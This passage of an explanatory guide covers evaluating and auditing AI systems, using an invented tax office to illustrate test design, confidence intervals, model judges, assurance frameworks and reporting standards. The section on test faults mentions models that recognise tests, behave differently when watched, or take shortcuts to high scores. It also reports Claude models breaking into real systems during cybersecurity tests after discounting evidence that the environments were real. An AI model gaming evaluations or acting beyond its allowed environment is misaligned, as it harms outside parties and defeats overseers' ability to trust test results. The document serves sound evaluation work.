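- **A US university.** Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

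If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves the student to about the 36th. All three results could be right, because each trial supports a conclusion only about its own students, its tutor and the way they used it. Random assignment makes the two groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't make students in Sierra Leone comparable with American undergraduates.

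The trials differed in the students' age, the product, the teacher's role and the outcome measured, so nobody can tell from these results alone which difference mattered. The clearest clue comes from Tennessee, where students rarely opened the tutor and so couldn't have gained much from it. A school that wants to repeat the gains in Sierra Leone should at least ask whether its own teachers would lead the sessions.

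The invented tax office should treat a vendor's success story in the same way. Suppose another office halved its errors with the assistant but had no letter templates before. Part of the improvement may have come from having any standard text, in which case an office with good templates would gain less. The tax office can list such differences before it relies on the result, then test those that might change its decision in a short trial with its own clerks.

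### From the protocol to the transcripts

Two official documents set out the practical steps of an automated test. NIST published the first, AI 800-2, as a draft on 30 January 2026. The comment period ended on 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December 2026. The second document, *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU. The network completed the guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

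Neither document covers everything the tax office needs. The network's guidance covers existing tests, but not how to build new ones or study how AI changes people's performance. NIST has since published drafts on both topics. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for designing an organisation's own assessment, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027. The main steps of an automated test still work well enough for the office.

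**Writing the protocol.** The protocol specifies which letters the evaluator will use, the assistant's instructions and settings, how many times it will answer each letter, and how reviewers will score the replies. According to the International Network, reviewers should always score every system by the same criteria, but the instructions may differ if each system works best with its own. When comparing two vendors, the office can let each write the instructions for its own product, as long as the same reviewers apply the same definition of a material error to both products.

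Before paying for 1,000 reviews, the evaluator should run a pilot that puts perhaps 20 letters through the whole procedure. This can reveal problems such as software that cuts off long replies or a search function that still points to last year's tax rules, though the sample is too small to estimate the error rate.

**The evaluator should make a fair effort to bring out the system's ability.** A poor score may mean only that the evaluator gave the model unclear instructions. The evaluator should therefore improve the instructions before the final test, using letters that won't appear in it. The International Network calls tuning on the same data that produces the final result one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. The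 tax office needs a precise error rate, so it should instead keep most of its letters for the final test. With 1,250 letters, it might use five for first experiments, 245 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

How hard an evaluator should try to improve a model's performance depends on the question. Someone investigating whether a model could help with a cyberattack should try hard, because they want to know the most it can do. The tax office wants to know how well the assistant will perform in its clerks' ordinary work. If the evaluator finds better instructions, the office must also use them in the live system, or the test will have measured a different assistant from the one the clerks use.

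The evaluator should save every letter, draft, search result and score, along with the versions and settings that produced them, because an average alone won't help anyone investigate a strange result. Model versions matter because outputs can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, and two companies may serve the same model with different capabilities.

The evaluator should **read the transcripts**, which are complete records of each run, including any searches or other steps before the answer. Reading failed and unusual runs can show that the assistant misunderstood an instruction, refused a harmless request, or found the right rule and then ignored it. The evaluator should read some successful runs too, since a correct deadline may have come from a lucky guess. When there are too many transcripts to read, a model can pick out the ones that need attention. NIST found that models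 did this best when given concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore, and it expects evaluators to keep combining model review with manual inspection.

### Calculating the interval

Suppose that the evaluator now has 400 scored replies, and 16 of them contain a material error. The observed rate is 4%. The office can calculate the interval around it with a formula named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson:

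(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of replies, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 errors in 400 replies, this gives

(0.0448 ± 0.0198) / 1.0096, or 2.5% to 6.4%.

The interval includes 6%, so the office continues testing under its decision rule. With 40 errors in 1,000 replies, the same formula gives an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, which would let the office adopt the AI system.

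The choice of formula can change the decision. Many introductory textbooks use a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 16 errors in 400 replies, it gives 2.1% to 5.9%, and the office would adopt the assistant. The Wilson interval is more reliable for low error rates. If the true rate were 6%, the office would expect 24 errors in 400 replies, give or take about five, so finding only 16 would be unusual but not extraordinary. The office should name its formula in the plan it files before testing.

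### When 400 cases are worth fewer

Both formulas assume that each reply is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue. The 400 letters might consist of 80 groups of five, each about a single tax rule. If the assistant misunderstands a rule, it may get several of the five letters about it wrong.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (no more alike than any other two results) to 1 (always the same). With groups of size *m* and correlation *r*, the effective number of cases is

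*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 letters provide as much information as 400/1.8 ≈ 222 independent ones, so the interval widens to 2.1%–7.5%. The 1,000 letters would be equivalent to about 556 independent ones, and their interval would run from 2.7% to just under 6.0%, so the assistant would barely pass.

The same adjustment applies to repeated runs. Five drafts for each of 100 letters count as 500 independent cases only if the letter makes no difference to the result. If all five drafts of each letter always pass or fail together, they count as 100. Field trials can lose even more independent cases. If 20 clerks each answer 50 letters and the correlation among one clerk's replies is only 0.05, the 1,000 letters count as about 290. Recruiting more clerks would help more than collecting more replies from each.

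Evaluators with statistical expertise can model these effects in more detail. NIST did so with results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, using a method that can also estimate the difficulty of each question. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge adds another source of error. Suppose that the office's judge flags 80% of replies that contain a material error, which is its sensitivity, and passes 97% of sound replies, which is its specificity. If the true error rate is 4%, the judge will report

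0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0608, or about 6.1%.

The judge misses a fifth of the errors, yet the reported rate is too high, because there are 24 times as many sound replies to flag by mistake. An assistant that meets the office's limit would appear to miss it. The office can correct the rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

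In this case, (0.0608 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308/0.77 = 4%.

The correction works only if the office knows how accurate its judge is. The International Network advises evaluators to compare a judge's scores with human ones on a representative sample, but that sample has to be large when errors are rare. The same reported rate would mean a true rate of 2.7% if the specificity were really 96%, and 5.2% if it were 98%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, experts would have to read about 1,100 sound replies, more than the whole test contains.

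Using the judge to sort replies may be more efficient. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 61. Experts could read all of those and a random 300 of the remaining 939, then count the errors in the first group and estimate the number in the second. They would read 361 replies and get an estimate roughly as precise as one from 700 chosen at random. The office also wouldn't need to know the judge's accuracy in advance. The experts would still make mistakes, so the office would still need two of them to mark some of the same replies.

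### Faults in the test itself

No formula can rescue a test that was broken from the start. Several kinds of fault leave signs that an evaluator can look for:

| Fault | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Much better results on old items than on new ones of similar difficulty | Write new items, or keep them private |
| A wrong answer key | Several good systems give the same "wrong" answer | Have an expert review disputed items |
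| A model that recognises the test | It mentions being tested, or behaves differently when the setting looks more realistic | Make test cases look like ordinary work |
| A shortcut to a high score | Correct results without the steps needed to reach them | Read transcripts and restrict access to answers |
| A misconfigured environment | Empty replies, sudden failures or scores far from published ones | Run a pilot and inspect the connections |

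The most familiar kind of leak is benchmark questions ending up in a model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that avoids this by testing models on data they cannot have seen. In the invented tax office, answers could leak through the search function. If the office tests the assistant on last year's letters while the search function covers its archive, the assistant may find the replies that clerks actually sent. Its drafts would look excellent in the test but would be worse for new letters, which have no replies to find. The evaluator can prevent this by removing those replies from the archive before the test.

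Finding out whether a model has recognised a test is harder. Some models say so in their written reasoning, but the International Network notes that a model that doesn't say so may still have recognised the test. The office can put test letters into the clerks' normal queue, in the same format as the others. This also keeps the clerks from checking those drafts with unusual care, but somebody must then stop the test replies from going out.

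A faulty environment can also harm people outside the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environments were real.

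A similar accident could happen at the tax office if a test copy of the assistant were still connected to the outgoing mail and sent several hundred trial replies to real taxpayers. Before the first run, a technician should try to send a letter from the test copy to the office's own address and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

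## Assessing how a system was built and run

An assessor has to examine how people built a system and how they run it, because some problems don't show up in test results. In the invented tax office, the assistant could do well on 1,000 test letters even though nobody has the job of updating it when the tax rules change and the clerks' objections never reached the head of the office.

The assurance framework by Kim and colleagues is the most complete public set of materials for assessing how a system was built and run. It consists of a responsibility matrix, interview questions, a maturity matrix for grading the findings, and a report template. The assessor identifies the people involved, interviews them, collects records, and grades each part of the work. The assessor then turns the grades into a rating and makes recommendations to follow up on later visits.

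### Deciding whom to ask

The assessor first names a person for each of the six roles, from leaders to impacted communities. Four of the eleven people interviewed in the framework's pilots held more than one role.

A responsibility matrix then sets out how far each role is involved at each stage. Project managers often use four levels, known as RACI. Responsible people do the work, an accountable person answers for it, consulted people give their views beforehand, and informed people hear about it. Kim and colleagues left the cells of their published matrix empty because the right levels differ between systems. The invented tax office might fill it in like this:

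| Role | Value proposition and problem formulation | Data | Modelling | Testing | Deployment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: head of the office | Accountable | Informed | Informed | Accountable | Accountable |
| Designer: project manager | Responsible | Accountable | Accountable | Consulted | Consulted |
| Developers: vendor's engineers | Consulted | Responsible | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |
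| Deployers: office's IT staff | Consulted | Consulted | Informed | Responsible | Responsible |
| End-users: clerks | Consulted | Consulted | Informed | Consulted | Consulted |
| Impacted community: taxpayers' association | Consulted | Informed | Informed | Consulted | Consulted |

From the matrix, the assessor knows to ask the project manager, rather than the head of the office, who approved the collection of example letters. Filling it in can also expose a problem before the first interview. For example, the vendor and the IT staff will disagree about the last column if each believes the other keeps the tax rules up to date.

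To receive the top grade for involving people, an organisation must have involved each group as the matrix prescribes. The organisation and the assessor should agree on the matrix before the interviews begin, because an organisation that fills it in afterwards can describe whatever it did.

### Interviews and artifacts

The assessor asks everyone some general questions about each stage, such as who should own its key decisions, and then asks questions specific to each role. DSSG's *Interview Protocol*, which the Carnegie Mellon group published online with its other materials, has 41 main role-specific questions, plus optional follow-ups. Of the 41, 38 are for leaders, designers, developers and deployers, two are for impacted communities, and one is for end-users. This imbalance is odd in a framework meant to correct the neglect of end-users. An assessor at the tax office should prepare more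 questions for the clerks, who know best what happens to a draft after it appears on the screen.

Kim and colleagues also tell assessors to collect artifacts, which are the data, source code, models and documentation that the work produced. This should include any code the team used to analyse its test results, since a mistake there could make a poor system look good. In the invented office, the artifacts would include the example letters, the assistant's instructions with a history of changes, the vendor's test results and the log of clerks' corrections.

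In DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the template for the final report, process grades come from the interviews and outcome grades come from the artifacts. Assessors should not follow this division too strictly. If process grades rest only on interviews, a team that describes its work well may get better grades than it deserves. Some outcomes, such as whether the assistant fits into the clerks' day, also depend on what people say. It is safer to ask for evidence for each important answer, as in these examples for the invented office. The questions come from the protocol.

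| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| "What are some non-AI alternatives that you considered?" | Head of the office | Dated notes comparing the assistant with better templates |
| "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" | Head of the office | A written limit, and a record of the last time someone tested the off switch |
| "How do you use the output of the model to make a decision?" | Clerks | An hour spent watching clerks work, and the log of their corrections |

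### Grading each part of the work

The maturity matrix divides the work into five stages and 41 subcategories, from the system's purpose to its monitoring. The assessor grades each subcategory once for process and once for outcome, which makes 82 grades in all. The grades are 1 (Lagging), 2 (Basic), 3 (Intermediate) and 4 (Industry-Leading), and the matrix describes each of them separately for every subcategory. Slightly condensed, the row about considering alternatives at the value proposition stage reads as follows:

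| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team considered neither present practice nor simpler options without AI | There is no reason to believe that the system would be better than present practice in any relevant respect |
| 2. Basic | The team considered present practice as a baseline | There is some reason to believe that it would be better than present practice in all key respects, such as scale and speed |
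| 3. Intermediate | The team also explored some simple options without AI, in limited depth | There is strong reason to believe that it would be better than present practice, and some reason to believe that it would be better than simple options without AI |
| 4. Industry-Leading | The team explored a sufficient number of options without AI, in great depth | There is strong reason to believe that it would be better than both |

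Suppose the invented tax office compared the assistant with its old templates and never thought of improving them. Its process grade is Basic, and its outcome grade can't be higher, however clearly the assistant beats the old templates, because nobody has reason to believe it would beat better ones. To reach the next level, the office needs to write improved templates for the most common letters and include them in the comparison. The framework's most useful feature is that an assessor who gives a low grade can always point to a specific next step like this.

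The descriptions still leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. One assessor might treat 16 errors in 400 replies as strong reason to believe that the assistant beats the old error rate of 6%, while another might see only some reason. The office could settle this beforehand by counting a result as strong reason only if its interval is entirely below 6%. The matrix also repeatedly refers to a "sufficient number" of alternatives or risks, which is harder to define.

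At least one description in the matrix is plainly a mistake. In the version published by DSSG, a team earns the top outcome grade for stakeholder engagement in several stages when all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated". The deployment stage has the same sentence without the "not", which is surely what the group meant.

Readers could also take the names of the levels to mean more than the research supports. A grade of Industry-Leading in the Carnegie Mellon matrix means that a system meets one research group's description of excellent practice. Kim and colleagues based the descriptions on earlier research, industry practice and their own experience of building AI systems, and did not survey companies to find out what the leading ones do. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), which presents an earlier model from Microsoft, bases its 24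 dimensions and their levels on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners.

### From grades to a rating

The assessor then rates each of the five stages from 1 to 4. These ratings have a different meaning from the grades, though the two are easy to confuse.

| What the assessor finds in the stage | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of access prevents the assessor from grading at least one subcategory | 1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation |
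| The lowest grade is Lagging | 2. Adequate access, but the work falls short of baseline expectations |
| The lowest grade is Basic | 3. The work meets baseline expectations, without evidence of best practice |
| The lowest grade is Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4. The work meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

The overall rating is the lowest of the five stage ratings. If the assessor can grade everything, the rules therefore reduce to a single formula:

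Overall rating = the lowest of the 82 grades + 1, up to a maximum of 4

Kim and colleagues' rules for rating stages are ambiguous. A stage gets a rating of 2 "if any subcategory rating (for both process and output) is 1". This could mean that one grade of 1 (Lagging) of either kind is enough, or that a subcategory must be Lagging in both. Under the second reading, a subcategory with a process grade of 4 and an outcome grade of 1 would fit none of the rules, and the stage would have no rating. The first reading is probably the intended one because it always produces a rating.

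Now suppose that the invented tax office has done nearly everything superbly. It has also planned carefully how to respond if the assistant starts misstating deadlines, but nobody has built a way to detect the problem or turn the assistant off. The office gets an outcome grade of 1 for risk management, in the deployment and monitoring stage, and its other 81 grades are all 4. Four stages have a rating of 4, and deployment and monitoring has a rating of 2, so the overall rating is 2. The average grade is

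(81 × 4 + 1) / 82 ≈ 3.96.

The table compares this office with three others.

| Grades | Average grade | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 81 Industry-Leading, one Lagging | 3.96 | 2 |
| All 82 Basic | 2.00 | 3 |
| All 82 Intermediate | 3.00 | 4 |
| 81 Industry-Leading, one impossible to grade | 4.00 for the 81 | 1 |

An office that does everything at the Basic level gets a better rating than one that excels at everything else but can't shut off its assistant. An assistant that nobody can stop may send out hundreds of wrong deadlines, and excellent documentation won't help the people who receive them. Averaging the second office's scores would give 3.96 and hide this problem.

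### What the rules reward

The rules work less well when the single Lagging grade is for something minor. All subcategories count equally, so an office that has an off switch but kept no accessible record of how it chose its model would also get a 2. A reader who sees only the overall rating can't tell these two offices apart.

A top rating can also hide weaknesses, because Intermediate grades are enough to earn it. For example, a system gets an Intermediate outcome grade for its external impact if there is strong evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms but no plan to mitigate the harms. That system could still meet "state-of-the-art industry standards". An organisation that cares mainly about its rating has no reason to go beyond Intermediate. The report template includes recommendations for moving up from Lagging and Basic but not from Intermediate, although Kim and colleagues say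 recommendations should continue up to the highest level.

The rule on missing access is sensibly meant to prevent an organisation from getting a good rating by hiding its worst documents, but it may still encourage hiding them. Suppose the invented office's vendor knows that one of its records would lead to a Lagging grade. If the vendor supplies the record, the system gets a 2, which publicly marks the work as below baseline expectations. If the vendor withholds it, the system gets a 1 for inadequate access, which readers may take for an administrative problem. Kim and colleagues don't specify what happens when a stage has both a Lagging grade and a missing one, but presumably the lower rating applies. If so, withholding one harmless document could replace a damaging rating with a vaguer one.

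Organisations that buy a language model face another difficulty in the modelling stage, where a team with results for only one model gets a Lagging outcome grade for its choice of model. If the invented office bought the vendor's assistant without comparing any others, this alone would limit its overall rating to 2, even if the assistant performed very well. To reach the top grade, a team must compare a wide range of models, from simple to complex, and try a reasonable range of settings for each. This makes sense for someone building a system to predict which tax returns contain errors, but an office buying a finished product can't do most of it. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested changes for these cases, such as a separate role for "integrators" or different stages. Another option would be to mark the row as inapplicable and explain why, but the published rules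 don't provide for this.

A rating that depends on the lowest of 82 grades is also sensitive to the assessor's mistakes. Suppose that an assessor wrongly gives a grade of Lagging only 1% of the time, and that these mistakes are independent of each other. A system that deserves a 4 then has a

1 − 0.99⁸² ≈ 56%

chance of getting a 2. In practice, a team would probably contest some of these grades and get them corrected. Even so, a second person should check every Lagging grade before the assessor calculates the rating.

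The tax office could keep the matrix and replace the rating rules. Before the assessment, it would choose a few subcategories where a Lagging grade would block approval, such as the off switch, monitoring and the protection of taxpayers' data. The report would show the other grades separately. It would also list anything the assessor could not grade, explain why and name anyone who refused access. The report would be harder to compare with other organisations' ratings, but the head of the office could use it to decide what to fix.

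### Two pilots and six experts

Both pilots took place in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. For the first, Kim and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked on the private firm's document-tagging tool, which the firm had already decommissioned. Between them, they had served as leaders, designers, developers and deployers. For the second, Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people at the public agency, including three end-users. The agency was still testing its housing-allocation system.

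According to the interviews about the tagging tool, leaders pushed for the project because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, even though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody adequately consulted the employees whose work it was supposed to support. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Employees responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

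An early assessment might have spared the firm this expense, as Kim and colleagues argue. The pilot is weak evidence for that, though, because the researchers already knew the project had ended when they looked for its faults. With hindsight, most failed projects seem to have had obvious warning signs. The evidence would be stronger if assessors found the same signs in projects whose outcomes they didn't know.

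The researchers also used what they learned from the first interviews about the tagging tool to help develop the maturity matrix. They then applied the matrix to the same tool, found gaps in their interview questions, and revised the questions before the second pilot. This is a reasonable way to design a framework, but it means that only the housing pilot tested the materials on a case the researchers had not used to develop them.

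In the housing pilot, one end-user wanted concrete information about the system's effects on people but had no way to get it. The interviews also showed how quickly an organisation loses the knowledge an assessor needs. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and people struggled to remember work from long before. In the document-tagging project, the leader had joined after the early decisions were made. An assessor who arrives late may have to rely on people guessing at their predecessors' reasons, which is a good reason to write decisions down and start assessing early.

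Some people without a technical background found the questions difficult. The same end-user understood the framework in theory but found it so different from their usual way of thinking about the work that their answers might not have helped. This person also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Kim and colleagues couldn't check this because they interviewed nobody from that group. They recommend adapting the questions to each person. In the invented office, an assessor could ask a taxpayer to read two letters and say what each one requires and by when. The assessor would probably learn more this way than by asking how the model might affect the taxpayer.

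The six outside experts gave mostly favourable opinions of the framework. Three had worked at large financial services companies, two were lawyers at a large car company, and one directed a non-profit. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they saw a presentation of about ten minutes and then discussed the framework. Most thought it covered the right stages and people, and that experienced professionals could learn it easily. But none of them had used it, so these were predictions.

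One expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three experts worried that assessors might make mistakes because they lacked certain skills or judged the same evidence differently. One of them said these mistakes could have severe consequences if the system was risky.

Getting companies to take part was also a problem. The lawyer who couldn't imagine any former employer accepting outside assurance pointed out that internal teams usually know the business and the system better. Three experts thought companies might be more willing if the process were designed for their industry. Participants also suggested asking people fewer questions about stages they didn't know well, and perhaps replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would save time but make it harder for an assessor to follow up on a vague answer.

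These opinions come from a small and possibly sympathetic group of experts, whom Kim and colleagues found through their own professional contacts, relevant industry organisations and referrals. A research centre sponsored by PwC supported the work, which is another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues expect trained experts and large firms to conduct AI assurance, much as they conduct financial audits, so firms like PwC could benefit if it became standard. Nothing in the paper suggests that this affected the findings, and Kim and colleagues report the experts' doubts openly.

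### The rating the pilots could have earned

The most important limitation is the lack of outcome evidence, since Kim and colleagues obtained no data, performance records or documentation in either pilot. They describe the problems they found but do not rate either system.

Under their own rules, both systems would have to get a 1 for inadequate access, because one missing grade is enough to determine the overall rating. The report template bases outcome grades on artifacts, so without any, the assessor couldn't grade outcomes in any of the five stages. Even an assessor who accepted interviews as evidence for some outcomes couldn't grade a model's performance without seeing results.

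This doesn't invalidate the interview findings. The firm didn't need access to the code to learn that nobody wanted its tagging tool. But the pilots tested only the interviews and the process half of the matrix, not the outcome half or the rating rules. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often struggle to get artifacts such as code unless the law requires it. If researchers working with cooperative organisations collected none, commercial assessors may often have to give a 1 as well. An organisation that wants a more useful rating should agree on the list of artifacts before it pays for the first interview.

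### Other ways to examine the work

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, had already set out a procedure with interviews and document collection in its *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (2025) when Kim and colleagues published their Carnegie Mellon framework. Their claim that no public framework of this kind existed before theirs is therefore too strong. The framework is more distinctive for combining role-specific questions, grades and rating rules, though earlier frameworks handle some things better.

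*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, describes an audit that an organisation's own staff carry out before launching an AI system. The auditors clarify the system's purpose and likely effects, map the people and components involved, collect documents, test the system, and decide with the engineers what to change. The paper illustrates these steps with two imaginary projects, a tool for screening reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The audit could lead the photo booth's developers to use more varied training data and keep the automatic trigger off until users give permission, while the child-abuse tool may have to be cancelled.

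These auditors rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is, then concentrate their tests on the worst ones. Such a ranking would help correct the equal weighting in the Carnegie Mellon matrix by making a missing off switch count for more than a missing note about the choice of model. The main drawback is that internal auditors work for the same employer as the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

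Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a much narrower "criterion audit". An independent auditor checks whether a system meets every item on a public list of criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and which parts the audit covers.
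2. The organisation submits documents to show that it meets each criterion.
3. The auditor checks whether this evidence is true.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

The third step would strengthen the Carnegie Mellon framework. Auditors might examine official communication logs or watch someone repeat a calculation instead of accepting a description of it. In the invented tax office, an assessor could ask the IT staff to switch off the assistant, and time them.

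Lam and colleagues applied their method to New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an independent audit of whether a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. Eight of their 14 criteria concern this statistical analysis, three concern who is accountable for the risk of bias, and three concern the organisation's own risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics, but Lam and colleagues argue that auditors can't judge the figures without knowing how the organisation produced them. For instance, a risk assessment might reveal that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor would then need to check whether the statistics account for this.

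A pass or fail is easier to understand than a rating based on 82 grades, but it is only as good as the criteria and the law behind them. Under the New York law, an employer can comply even if its tool fails, as long as the audit took place within the past year and the employer published a summary. Lam and colleagues also warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. They all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest in seeing such audits spread.

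ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the management standard, covers the organisation rather than a particular AI system. It sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the invented tax office and its vendor could seek certification.

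A certificate could save an assessor some work, for example by showing that the vendor has a procedure for handling complaints. It wouldn't show whether the vendor followed the procedure for this assistant, or whether the office's clerks know how to report a wrong deadline. The standard also requires each organisation to set the scope of its own management system. Before relying on the vendor's certificate, the tax office should ask to see the scope statement and check that it covers the product on offer.

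## Reporting an evaluation so that others can check it

The invented tax office now has its test results and an assessment of how people built and run the assistant. Its report on both will have three main kinds of reader.

A researcher who wants to rerun the test needs the exact version of the assistant, its instructions and settings, the test letters or access to them, the scoring rules, and the score for each letter. The head of the office needs the error rate with its interval, the clerks' own error rate, the limits of the test, and the decision rule the office preregistered. A taxpayer needs to know whether the office uses the assistant for letters like theirs, how often those letters are wrong, who checks them, and how to get a mistake corrected.

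Most guidance is written for researchers and managers. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site for the international network of AI institutes, sets out a minimum for any report: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflicts of interest. The list would help both groups, but it doesn't cover how someone affected by the system can challenge a result.

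Even decision-makers may get little from current reports. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts for *Audit Cards* and concluded that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time and often read them only at a high level.

### How Evaluation Cards assembles a record

Evaluation Cards, the proposal by Reuel and colleagues, tries to serve researchers and decision-makers from the same records. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists, and built a working website for the published results of language models. Evaluators don't have to fill in another form, because software assembles each record from three existing kinds of source:

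1. Auto-BenchmarkCards describe the benchmarks. A language model writes each card from the benchmark's paper and web pages, and a further step checks the facts.
2. Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of test results, supplies the scores, the name of whoever ran the test, and any settings on record.
3. Public catalogues of models supply details such as release dates and sizes.

The software then matches names, since one source may write "gpt-4" where another writes "OpenAI GPT-4". Finally, it places each score on a path with five levels. For GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, the path is as follows:

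| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path doesn't resolve every discrepancy. Elsewhere in the paper, Reuel and colleagues list GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest score comes from Artificial Analysis, the same collection that supposedly gave 99.4%. The paper doesn't explain why these two figures differ. Users can adjust how long GPT-5 reasons, so both may be right for different settings.

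Evaluation Cards also calculates four "signals" that show readers how far they can rely on a score:

- **Reproducibility.** The software checks whether the record contains the minimum needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, this means the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. Tests of agents also need the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
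- **Completeness.** This is the share of 28 fields that have an entry, including the benchmark's goals, scoring method and known limitations. A field with four parts counts as half full if two of them have entries.
- **Provenance.** The record shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, whether anyone else reported it too, and which risks people associate with the benchmark.
- **Comparability.** The software flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric if the gap between the highest and the lowest exceeds 5% of the metric's full range. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 differ by 98.9 − 84.7 = 14.2 points out of 100, well above that threshold.

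Readers can view the records in two modes. The research mode names each missing setting and lists the differences between test set-ups. The default summary mode gives the same information in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One policy specialist told the team that the time this saves is "huge", but the team has not yet systematically tested how well people can use the site.

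Neither mode is designed for people affected by an AI system. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, has added a guide for the general public that compares a benchmark score with a student's exam result. It suggests that readers ask which exam it was, who graded it, whether someone else could get a similar result, and whether it covered the topics they care about. These questions are useful for judging a model, but the answers wouldn't tell a taxpayer who was given the wrong deadline whom to call.

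### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues used the system to audit public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations in June 2026. (The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and its main text 101,955.)

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could someone rerun the test? | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one field needed to do so |
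| How well documented are the benchmarks? | The median benchmark is 10.7% complete |
| Has anyone else reported a result? | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have only one reporting party |
| Do different organisations agree? | Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups with several reporters (51.9%) |
| Who documents their tests better? | For 180 pairs that both reported, developers filled in 0.0% of the base fields and outsiders 16.6% |

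The base fields are temperature and maximum output length. According to these figures, almost nobody could properly check a published score, and developers are worse at reporting than outsiders. But the software can only count what is in its collection, so each figure depends on how the team gathered the data as well as on what evaluators published.

### How far the gaps reflect the collection

The completeness figure is the least informative. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an Auto-BenchmarkCard. In the paper's detailed analysis of GPT-5, benchmarks with a card score 93% for completeness (26 of 28 fields) and those without one score 11% (3 of 28). The two fields missing from benchmarks with a card, a preregistration link and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained, are empty for every benchmark in the collection.

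Completeness therefore depends almost entirely on whether a card exists. Two-thirds of the benchmarks have no card, so the median is 3/28, or 10.7%. If the team generated cards for the rest, the median could rise to about 93% without any benchmark's creators publishing anything new. Some of those benchmarks may be poorly documented, but we can't tell how many from the median.

Missing settings are a more serious problem, though the 96.5% probably overstates it. Some settings are blank because the collection took a score from a summary page without the details. Reuel and colleagues show one such record, for GPT-4o's results in HELM, a Stanford project that tests models on many benchmarks. The record lists both the version of the testing software and the platform that ran the model as "unknown". HELM also releases results for individual questions, so a reader willing to look through them could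 learn more than the record contains.

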